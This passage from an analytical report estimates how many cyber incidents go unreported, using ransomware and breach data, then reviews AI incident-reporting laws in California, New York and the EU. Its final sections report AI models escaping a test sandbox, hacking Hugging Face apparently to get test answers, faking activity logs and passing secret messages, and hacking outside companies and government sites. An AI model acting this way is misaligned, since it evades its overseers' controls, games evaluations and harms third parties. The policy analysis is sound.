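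This is unusually direct evidence. Ransomware attackers demand payment, so almost every victim knows about the attack, and the 20% reporting rate mostly reflects victims' decisions about whether to report. If that rate applies to all 1,500 victims, about 300 reported and 1,200 did not.

However, accounts differ on which reports the figure counts. FBI director Christopher Wray gave the same 20% at the press conference on the takedown. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) describes it as the share of victims who reported to law enforcement during the operation, while Kochman's *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push* (2023) describes it as the share of victims worldwide who reported to government authorities. Kaiser mentioned only reports to the FBI, but a German hospital would normally call the German police. If 60% of the victims were American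 and no foreign victims reported to the FBI, the American reporting rate would be 33%.

The 20% may also be too low because FBI agents contacted victims during attacks and warned some organisations that did not yet know they were targets. Some of them would presumably have reported if the FBI had not called first.

The FBI had used the same number before it had Hive's records. In November 2021, Bryan Vorndran of its cyber division told Congress that the bureau saw, at best, about 20% of intrusions in the country (The Washington Times, 2021). Friedman (2023), in *Stakeholders highlight ransomware trends under limited visibility*, treats the Hive result as confirmation, but it is weak confirmation because Vorndran's estimate covered every kind of intrusion in the United States, while the Hive figure covered a single gang's victims around the world.

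Underreporting continued after the takedown. According to April 2026 testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee, only a fraction of attacks are reported to the FBI, and reported ransomware attacks have risen by more than 20% since 2023. That rise could reflect more attacks or a higher reporting rate, for example an increase from 20% to 24%.

### How two incomplete lists can reveal a total

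Police rarely obtain a gang's victim list. Capture-recapture estimates a total, including the cases nobody saw, from the overlap between ordinary incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. The formula is

total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

Suppose the police in some region know of 60 ransomware attacks. An incident-response company, which helps victims recover, knows of 40, and 12 attacks are on both lists. The police therefore know about 12 of the company's 40 cases, or 30%. If they also know about 30% of all attacks, their 60 cases imply a total of 200:

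60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different attacks (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves 112 on neither.

The formula requires the lists to be independent, meaning that an attack that appears on one list is as likely as any other to appear on the second. In the next table, the true total stays at 200 and only the relationship between the lists changes.

| Relationship between the lists | Overlap | Estimated total |
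|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 200 |
| The company urges its clients to call the police | 24 | 100 |
| Victims hire the company so that they can avoid the police | 6 | 400 |

Lists can also be dependent when nobody on either side has any contact with the other. Suppose attackers hit 100 large companies and 100 small ones, and each list independently picks up half of the large companies and a tenth of the small ones. Each list then has 60 attacks, with 26 in common (25 large and one small), and the formula gives

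60 × 60 ÷ 26 ≈ 138

This estimate is too low because large companies dominate both lists. Calculating each size separately gives the correct answer, 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100 large companies and 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100 small ones. But this works only for differences researchers can see. If some victims are more secretive and avoid every list, the estimate will be too low and researchers won't be able to tell from the data.

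Matching errors have the opposite effect. If a victim appears under two different names, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

### Ransomware in the Netherlands

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for attacks on Dutch businesses. The abstract gives the period as 2019 to 2023, but the data end in December 2022. The study combined three lists: 434 attacks from police reports, 69 from the leading Dutch incident-response company and 61 from leak sites, where gangs publish the names or data of victims who refuse to pay. Matching victims by name, size and date left 477 different attacks.

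| Company size (employees) | On at least one list | Missing from all lists (95% interval) | Estimated total | Share on any list | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (251 or more) | 57 | 81 (55–123) | 138 | 41% | 35% |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 131 (98–190) | 219 | 40% | 34% |
| Small (1–50) | 332 | 2,373 (1,273–7,057) | 2,705 | 12% | 11% |

The 41% and 40% include attacks that appear only on the other two lists, although the paper describes them as the shares of attacks reported to the police. The last column counts only police reports, using the paper's breakdown of the overlaps. Meurs and colleagues consider the estimate for small companies unreliable, but their earlier work suggests that small victims seldom report. They estimated a reporting rate between 2.8% and 5.1% for Deadbolt, a type of ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses.

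The Dutch lists show that an estimate based on only two lists can be too low. Police knew of 48 attacks on large companies, and the incident-response company knew of 11, ten of which the police also knew about. The two-list formula gives 48 × 11 ÷ 10 ≈ 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 that the three lists together contain. The estimate is too low apparently because the incident-response company's clients went to the police much more often than other victims did.

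With a third list, researchers can estimate a relationship like this one instead of assuming it does not exist. Meurs and colleagues prefer a model that links the police to the incident-response company but not directly to the leak sites. When they add a direct link between the police and the leak sites, the estimated number of missing attacks roughly doubles, to 169 for large companies and 274 for medium ones, and the police reporting rate drops to about 21% for both.

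The choice between the two models is close, as one standard statistical criterion favours the first and another favours the second. Meurs and colleagues attribute the higher numbers to unstable data for small companies, and when they left those companies out, they again got 81 and 130 missing attacks. But there is good reason to expect a link between police reports and leak sites. Once a gang has published a victim's name, the victim has less to lose by going to the police, while a company that pays quickly may appear on neither list. If the two are linked this way, the true reporting rate is below 35%, perhaps well below.

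### A Swiss estimate from police records alone

*Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026), a preliminary paper, estimates a much larger hidden share using a different method and only one list. It uses police records of cyber incidents, mostly online fraud, at companies in two Swiss cantons, with 1,285 incidents in St Gallen from 2016 to 2023 and 360 in Zug from 2016 to 2024. In an average month, the police recorded an incident at about 0.03% of companies in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug. The paper estimates true monthly rates of 11% to 18% in St Gallen and 2% to 10% in Zug, which would mean that more than 99% of incidents never reached the police records.

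Bellert and colleagues treat the recorded rate as the incident rate multiplied by the reporting rate. To separate the two, they look for circumstances that should affect only one. Working from home during the pandemic might expose companies to more attacks without making them more willing to report. A new reporting law, or a legal form with stricter disclosure duties, might make companies report more without exposing them to more attacks. If recorded incidents rise after such a law takes effect, the researchers attribute the rise to reporting.

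These changes can show how each rate moves but much less about its level, because the product of the two rates stays the same if one doubles and the other halves. A recorded rate of 0.03% could mean that 18% of companies suffered an incident and 0.17% of those reported it, or that 1.8% suffered one and 1.7% of those reported it. The choice between these possibilities depends mainly on the shape of the probability curves that the method assumes. Bellert and colleagues' tests also suggest that the chosen circumstances affect both rates, and they advise caution.

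The highest estimate is hard to believe unless it includes a great many trivial attempts. If 18% of companies suffered an incident each month, and the months were independent, about nine in ten would suffer at least one a year, yet most companies in the canton have a single employee. The paper supports the general view that police learn of few incidents at small companies, but its 99% figure is much weaker evidence than the Dutch or Hive figures.

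### What organisations tell interviewers

Surveys can reach companies that do not appear on any list. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, published in April 2026, covered 2,112 businesses, 43% of which had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, 40% reported their most disruptive breach to someone outside the organisation, while 81% told their directors or trustees. If both percentages refer to the same businesses, at least 41% told their directors or trustees but nobody outside the organisation.

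The survey does not show that British companies conceal 60% of serious breaches, because it also counts attempts that failed. About half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing (fraudulent emails or websites), and the median cost of the most disruptive breach was £0, so many of the businesses that stayed silent had little to report. However, the question covered only each business's worst breach, which a business was probably more likely to report than a typical one. Ransomware would make a better comparison with the Dutch and Hive figures, but only 1% of businesses had experienced it, too few for a reliable reporting rate.

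Statistics Netherlands has asked companies specifically about ransomware. According to Meurs and colleagues, 48% of large victims, 43% of medium ones and 25% of small ones in 2021 and 2022 said they had told the police. The paper also gives an overall rate of 18%, which must have a different basis because it is lower than all three of these rates.

Meurs and colleagues say the survey supports their own estimates, but the two sources fit together badly. In the survey, an average of 3.2% of large companies suffered a ransomware attack each year, compared with 1.3% in the capture-recapture study. The Netherlands had about 2,600 large companies, so the survey implies this many police reports a year:

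2,600 × 3.2% × 48% ≈ 40

The police list had 48 such attacks in four years, or 12 a year. Even if all 48 had happened in the survey's two years, that would be only 24 a year. Meurs and colleagues point out that respondents may have included attempted attacks and attacks on a supplier. Some may also have said they told the police because it seemed the right answer, or because they remembered a phone call that never became a formal report.

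Memory is a problem in any survey that asks about a whole year, especially when one person answers for a whole company. Meurs and colleagues cite research in which 30.8% of victimised companies answered "don't know" or gave no answer, and note that only about half of the companies approached take part in a similar crime survey in England and Wales. The British cyber survey selects businesses at random, and according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, interviewers reach most of them by telephone, which helps to include those with little online presence. But companies selected at random can still refuse to take part or answer dishonestly, and Bellert and colleagues argue that they have reasons to hide attacks even in a confidential survey.

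Surveys also miss attacks that nobody noticed. In the British survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, but only 42% of those in the smallest category did. The government suggests that small organisations may be worse at spotting attacks. The survey's main question changed in 2023/2024, so earlier results are not comparable with later ones.

### Where the designs agree

The Hive records, the Dutch lists and the surveys all suggest that fewer than half of the victims who know about an attack report it to the authorities. For ransomware, the estimates range from about 20% for Hive's victims to a self-reported 48% for large Dutch companies. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because the survey implies more police reports than the police received, and accounting for the likely link between Dutch police reports and leak sites would lower the capture-recapture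 estimate. The share-price study shows that some large companies knew about attacks and waited for someone else to reveal them, though it does not provide a reporting rate.

Smaller companies also seem to report less. The Dutch lists and the Dutch survey both show this. Even among the public companies that Amir and colleagues studied, those that withheld attacks had an average market value of $27 billion, compared with $48 billion for those that disclosed them.

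The designs give conflicting results on severity. Meurs and colleagues find that victims report serious online crimes more often than minor ones, whereas Amir and colleagues find that companies hide their worst attacks. Both could be right, because the first finding concerns reports to the police and the second concerns disclosure to investors. A company whose systems have stopped working needs help, which the police can often give without publicity. Investors offer no such help, and telling them may lower the share price, with a larger drop for a more damaging attack. A severe attack may therefore be more likely than a mild one to reach the police and less likely to reach the public.

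## How much a voluntary regime conceals

The estimates so far differ in the kind of incident, who receives the report, and whether the law already required reporting, so there is no single figure for the share of incidents that stay hidden under a voluntary regime.

Two Dutch surveys found that smaller businesses are far more likely to say they would report a cybercrime to the police than to report one they have suffered. *To report or not to report* (Matthijsse, Van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2025), as summarised by THUAS, a university in The Hague, covered 189 freelancers and small or medium-sized businesses that had suffered a ransomware attack. Only about 18% had contacted the police. When the researchers described an imaginary attack to 2,496 entrepreneurs who had never suffered one, about 92% said they would contact the police. *Cybercrime Reporting Behaviors Among Small- and Medium-Sized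 Enterprises in the Netherlands* found a similar gap within a single survey. Most owners said they would report the fictional crimes they read about, but they had told the police about only 14.1% of the cybercrimes they had suffered.

### The estimates side by side

| Incidents | Recipient | Was reporting compulsory? | Reporting rate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious data breaches in Australia | Privacy regulator | Not until 2018 | 7–14% | Too low if many later reports were trivial, too high if compliance was below half |
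| Hive's ransomware attacks worldwide | FBI or other authorities | Generally not | 20% | Too low for American victims, too high because the FBI contacted some victims first |
| Ransomware at large and medium Dutch companies (three lists) | Police | No | 34–35% | Probably too high |
| Ransomware at large Dutch companies (survey) | Police | No | 48% | Too high, since police records contain fewer cases |
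| Ransomware at smaller Dutch businesses (survey) | Police | No | 18% | Unclear |
| All cybercrime at smaller Dutch businesses (survey) | Police | No | 14% | Too low for serious crimes |
| Worst breach of the year at British businesses (survey) | Anyone outside the business | Only for some breaches | 40% | Too low for serious breaches, too high for reports to authorities |
| Attacks on American public companies, 2010–2015 | Investors | Only under general disclosure rules | At most 75% | Too high, since it omits attacks that nobody revealed |
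| American breaches of personal data, 2015 | The public | Yes, in most states | At most 62% | Too high, since it omits breaches that companies illegally kept quiet |

An average of these rates would be meaningless because they measure different things. Australia's figure measures reports to a regulator, and Hive's measures reports to the police and other authorities. The American figure for 2015 measures publication under laws that already required companies to notify victims, so it is not an estimate for a voluntary regime.

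Businesses in the British survey told banks and card companies about breaches more often than they told the authorities. According to the UK government, among businesses that told someone other than an IT provider or parent company, 26% told a bank or card company, 9% told Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting service, and 6% told the police. Even if these percentages applied to all of the 40% that told anyone outside, and no business told both the police and Action Fraud, only 6% of affected businesses would have reported their worst breach to either.

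Axios reports that most of Hive's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations. If the 20% reporting rate covers victims worldwide, as Kochman describes it, the American rate was below 40% even if every report came from an American victim.

### A range for incidents that companies knew about

The most useful measure of how much a voluntary regime conceals is the share of detected incidents that are serious enough to require a report under a law like Australia's but never reach the authorities. The Australian figures come closest to measuring this share. They imply that it was 86% under the voluntary regime if organisations fully complied with the mandatory law that followed, and 93% if they reported only half of the incidents the law covered.

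Some of the extra reports may have been trivial, or may have concerned breaches that nobody would have counted before. If g is the share of extra reports that were neither, then:

voluntary reporting rate = compliance × earlier reports ÷ (earlier reports + g × extra reports)

Reports to the OAIC rose by 973, from 159 to 1,132. If half of the extra reports were trivial or newly in scope:

full compliance: 159 ÷ (159 + 0.5 × 973) ≈ 25%

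half compliance: 0.5 × 25% ≈ 12%

The next table gives the hidden share under this and other assumptions.

| Assumption | Hidden share, full compliance | Hidden share, half compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All extra reports were genuine | 86% | 93% |
| Half of the extra reports were trivial or newly in scope | 75% | 88% |
| Half were trivial or newly in scope, and the law also doubled detection | 51% | 75% |
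| Only the 964 compulsory reports count, and half of the earlier voluntary reports were below the threshold | 92% | 96% |

Full compliance with notification duties is unlikely. In the first year, the OAIC had to use its power to direct an organisation to notify. The large differences among European countries also suggest that many organisations ignore them.

Assuming that half of the extra reports were trivial or newly in scope probably understates how much the voluntary scheme missed, since the new law covered a narrower set of breaches. The number of reports also reached a record in 2025, whereas it might have fallen as organisations learned where the threshold lay if they had been sending hundreds of needless reports. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* lists 1,205 breaches that year. Malicious or criminal activity caused 716 of them (59%), almost the same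 share as in the first year (60%). Organisations may have stayed cautious, but there is little sign that they sent many trivial reports early on and then stopped.

The table's last row allows for an error in the other direction. After the duty began, organisations still sent 168 voluntary reports, slightly more than the total for the year before. Many of the earlier reports probably also concerned breaches below the threshold, so organisations may have volunteered even fewer reports of serious breaches than the simple calculation implies.

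Ransomware provides a separate check because victims almost always know about the attack and few would consider it trivial. The hidden share is 80% for Hive's victims, 82% for the smaller Dutch businesses and about 65% for large and medium Dutch companies. The last figure rises to 79% if police reports and leak sites are linked, which seems likely.

A defensible estimate is therefore that a voluntary regime hides about 65% to 90% of detected, reportable incidents from the authorities. This range is a judgement, not a statistical confidence interval. The lower end comes from the Dutch lists, and the upper end is close to the Australian result, assuming 50% compliance and discounting half of the extra reports. A hidden share near 50% would require several favourable assumptions at once, or taking large Dutch companies' own survey answers at face value. A share above 90% is quite possible if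 compliance in Australia was poor.

The range does not apply to minor incidents. Among British businesses that told nobody outside about their worst breach, 72% said it was not significant enough, 10% did not know whom to tell and 5% thought that reporting would make no difference. Leaving out the breaches that silent businesses considered insignificant raises the reporting rate from 40% to

40 ÷ (40 + 0.28 × 60) ≈ 70%

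This figure is too high as an estimate for significant breaches, because many of the businesses that did tell someone had also suffered only minor ones. Only 19% of affected businesses had experienced a harmful outcome, such as losing money or data, so the survey is compatible with every harmed business having told someone, if only its bank, or with many having told nobody. The businesses were also judging the significance of their own breaches.

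### Incidents that nobody detected

The 65% to 90% range excludes incidents that organisations never noticed, which a reporting duty cannot reveal directly. If organisations detect 60% of incidents and voluntarily report 20% of those, the authorities learn of 12%. A reporting law with perfect compliance would raise this to 60%. If organisations detect only 30%, the same law would raise the share from 6% to 30%, and the authorities would still miss most incidents.

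Nobody has a reliable figure for the detection rate, but delays in noticing breaches suggest that it is well below 100%. IDCARE, a charity that supports victims of identity theft in Australia and New Zealand, told the OAIC that breached organisations took an average of 90 days to detect a breach and another 28 to notify people. Criminals who misused stolen credentials did so in fewer than ten days on average. Even organisations that discover a breach may miss part of it. In 28% of the cyber incidents reported in the Australian scheme's first year, the organisation did not know how the attackers had obtained its login details.

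Some kinds of breach are harder to notice than others. In the American notification letters that Bisogni and colleagues studied, the time from breach to notification was about five times as long for insider breaches as for accidental disclosures, and 71% longer for hacking than for accidental disclosures. Since detection accounts for much of that time, insider breaches are probably overrepresented among those that nobody ever finds. Ransomware is among the easiest to notice, so ransomware figures are a poor guide to how often other breaches are detected.

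Stolen data can also circulate without the company's knowledge. Troy Hunt runs a website where people can check whether their personal data has leaked, and he often contacts breached companies. In *The State of Data Breaches*, he says that data may be circulating widely on a popular hacking forum while he cannot tell whether the company knows. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that has detected a breach and kept quiet from one that has noticed nothing.

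### Whether hidden incidents are milder or graver

There is good evidence that organisations keep quiet about minor incidents. The Dutch survey behind the 14.1% figure found that the seriousness and type of crime best predicted whether a business told the police. *When do businesses report cybercrime?*, by Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, also found that the type of crime affected whether British businesses reported it. In the Dutch survey, the characteristics of the business often made no difference, yet small companies in the Dutch ransomware lists had a very low reporting rate. These findings may be compatible, because the survey covered only small and medium-sized businesses, and ransomware may do less damage at the smallest ones.

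The comparison of American states suggests that weak laws mainly keep small breaches off the public list. Bisogni and colleagues projected 1,264 published breaches for 2015 if every state had the strictest laws, and 1,005 if every state also added a risk-of-harm exemption. The other 259 breaches, about a fifth of the strict total, are ones that companies would have judged harmless, although the estimated effect of the exemption is not robust. In Australia, 83% of the breaches reported in the first year of compulsory reporting affected fewer than 1,000 people. This fits the pattern, but showing that the hidden breaches were smaller would also require the sizes of the breaches reported voluntarily before then.

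The causes of the Australian breaches suggest the opposite. Reports of human error rose less under the new law than reports of other breaches. Assuming full compliance with the law, organisations had apparently volunteered about 15% of breaches caused by human error but only 10% of the others. A larger share of attacks than of mistakes such as misdirected letters therefore went unreported under the voluntary scheme, unless attacks had become more common in the meantime.

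The share-price study's finding that companies withheld their more severe attacks may partly reflect outsiders' greater success in finding severe attacks. But the pattern also varied with executives' stock and option holdings. At companies whose top executives had above-median holdings relative to salary, withheld attacks averaged 5.5 on the ten-point severity index and disclosed ones 4.6. At the other companies, the averages were 4.3 and 4.4. The first group also withheld 33% of its attacks, compared with 23% for the second. If outsiders' success in finding severe attacks were the whole explanation, the severity gap should have been similar in both groups. The evidence is thin, because only 38 of these attacks were withheld and the severity difference was only marginally significant.

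The findings on small breaches and on severe attacks can both be true if incidents differ in how many outsiders know about them. An incident becomes public if the company discloses it or if an outsider does:

chance of becoming public = 1 − (1 − company discloses) × (1 − outsiders expose it)

Suppose companies disclose half of their minor incidents but only a fifth of their serious ones, and that, as in the earlier example, one in 5,000 data breach victims tells a journalist. A theft of trade secrets has no such victims, so its chance of exposure is 2% no matter how much damage it does.

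| Invented incident | Company discloses | Outsiders expose it | Becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach affecting 100 people | 50% | 2% | 51% |
| Data breach affecting 6,000 people | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| Minor theft of trade secrets | 50% | 2% | 51% |
| Grave theft of trade secrets | 20% | 2% | 22% |

Companies try harder to hide serious data breaches and trade secret thefts than minor ones. Serious data breaches come out anyway because so many victims can talk, so the breaches that stay hidden are mostly small. Companies do manage to hide serious trade secret thefts, and those are the thefts that stay hidden.

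Dutch companies seem readier to report a ransomware attack to the police when it is already public. In data from Meurs and colleagues, 40 large and medium companies appeared on gangs' leak sites, and the police had reports from 24 of them (60%), compared with an estimated 34–35% for all attacks on companies of those sizes. The police had reports from six of the 23 small companies on leak sites (26%), compared with an estimated 11% for all attacks on small companies. Another possible explanation is that companies that refuse to pay a ransom, and so end up on leak sites, are also more willing to involve the police.

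Researchers have less evidence about attacks with few outside witnesses, since they can study only those that came to light. Companies also don't always disclose large breaches of personal data. Hunt writes that when he contacts a company about data already in circulation, he often finds no press coverage, public statement or notice to victims. Victims can expose a breach only if they learn that their data has leaked and can tell where it came from.

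The share of incidents that stays hidden therefore differs from the share of harm that stays hidden. If the two hypothetical data breaches were equally common, more than a third of breaches would stay hidden, but those hidden breaches would account for only about a quarter of the people affected. Hidden thefts of trade secrets would instead account for a larger share of the damage than of the incidents.

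## What AI developers must report now, and what is known of the rest

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can have serious incidents that no customer or outside victim sees. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required them to report some of these incidents since January 1, 2026. It was the first American law of its kind. In July, an OpenAI test ended with a break-in at another company, and a state official said the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

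### The four kinds of reportable incident in California

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four kinds of event.

| Incident | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|
| Someone without authority accesses, changes or steals a model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from an event of the kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
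| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No actual harm, but a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If a spy copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the first three kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Only the fourth, deception, can cover a near miss, and it is easy to overlook. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026), a background paper for legislators, summarises the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than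 $1 billion in damage, and omits deception.

The July incident shows how hard the fourth kind is to apply. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had turned off safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service connecting the sandbox to the internet and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to the Assembly's paper, they carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

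This was a critical safety incident of the fourth kind only if three conditions held at once. One of them was that the models deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents built on the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Those findings make it much easier to argue that the models deceived OpenAI.

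The deception also had to happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena say the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not expect an attack on a real company. Their reading seems to fit the wording better.

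The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, but the models had escaped containment and attacked a company without human direction, which is close to some of the scenarios the law was written for.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before the findings about faked logs came out. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

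Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether the threshold is met, because it may not know at first whether a model deceived it or how much the episode indicates about catastrophic risk. As with the SEC's materiality test, the company is also the first to judge its own case. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on whether an incident is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, and would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

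Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the hack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill and lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Such monitoring could reveal more incidents even if the definition of a reportable incident stayed the same.

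The state can also obtain information through lawsuits, which can force a company to hand over internal records, but only about incidents the state already knows to ask about. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that poor safeguards led to the hack.

### Where California's reports go

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

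Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could use the same channel. Employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents have whistleblower protection, and fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). These provisions give the state some chance of learning about an incident that a developer would prefer not to report.

The public has much less chance of seeing the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that they are exempt from the state's public-records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. By contrast, California's attorney general publishes the notices that companies send to victims of large breaches of personal data.

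Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are also confidential, and are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state could learn from them about risks that have not yet caused a critical safety incident, but they are not a record of past incidents.

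From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incident reports each year. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official page for submitting reports, gives no count of them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

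The first summary may not settle this. A count of zero could mean that nothing met the threshold, that developers failed to detect incidents that did, or that they judged their own cases leniently. A small positive count would also be hard to interpret, because anonymous totals would not show whether one company had reported three incidents or three companies one each. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

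### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act requires no reports until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Arnold and Llerena note that New York, Illinois and California define the term "critical safety incident" identically. New York will therefore require reports of the same kinds of incidents as California, but sooner.

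New York requires reports to contain the same four items as California does, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to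 property or the environment. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

The act sets no deadline in days for these developers, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign it agree to make a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights even if no one is injured, so companies could have to report an incident under the code that California's law does not cover.

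European reports need not reach the public either, because the act requires officials to protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the EU to share such information with countries that have suitable confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn from Europe about an incident at an American company.

### Incidents that came out late or through someone else

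Because the mandatory reports are confidential, the best evidence of what developers leave out comes from incidents that became public some other way. The table lists five of these incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system | Early 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May 2026 | Early September 2026 | Reuters |
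| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | May 2026 | September 18, 2026 | Google, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal | June 18, 2026 | September 24, 2026 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face | July 9–13, 2026 | July 16, with OpenAI's role revealed on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The first is a conventional security intrusion, which Cade Metz reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). The hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and appeared to be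 a private individual.

The intrusion fell outside most disclosure laws because the hacker took no personal data and there were no public shareholders to inform. SB 53 would not have required a report either, because the hacker took no weights and injured nobody. This real case of the trade-secret theft described earlier became public after about 15 months, and only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

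In the other four cases, models did something their developers had not intended and reached systems belonging to somebody else. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the Australian case. The portal held aggregate statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken too long to reveal it. The gap was 98 days, close to the average of 102 days between breach and notification letter that Bisogni and colleagues found in the United States.

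These gaps are counted from the event, so they can include time before the developer found out as well as any concealment. For the Google and Australian cases, the public record does not show when the developer found out. Altman described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how OpenAI's agents had used the internet, so the company may have discovered some incidents months after they happened. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the Hugging Face hack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question.

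Hugging Face's case came to light faster. The company detected the intrusion itself and announced it three days after it ended. It suspected an AI agent but apparently didn't know whose. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on its first day, the 15-day deadline for telling the state would have been July 24 at the earliest, after the public already knew about the hack. The deadline could have mattered more for Google's hacks. If they had been reportable and Google had known about them in May, Cal OES would have heard by mid-June instead of reading about them in September, though the public might still have heard nothing.

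Outsiders also found other incidents. On September 25, the research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Transluce could find the attempt because it left traces outside OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI said its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways but that it had found no evidence of a compromise.

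This evidence does not establish a typical delay or a reporting rate. The table includes these incidents because they became public late or through someone else, so their average gap would overstate the delay for all incidents that become public. The table also omits every incident that never became public. A list compiled in July would have shown no such incidents at Google DeepMind or Meta. Late that month, KQED warned that the companies' silence did not mean they had had none. The Gemini hacks were by then about two months old, but Google did not confirm them until September. Meta disclosed its own case on August 5.

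### Incidents that developers found in their own records

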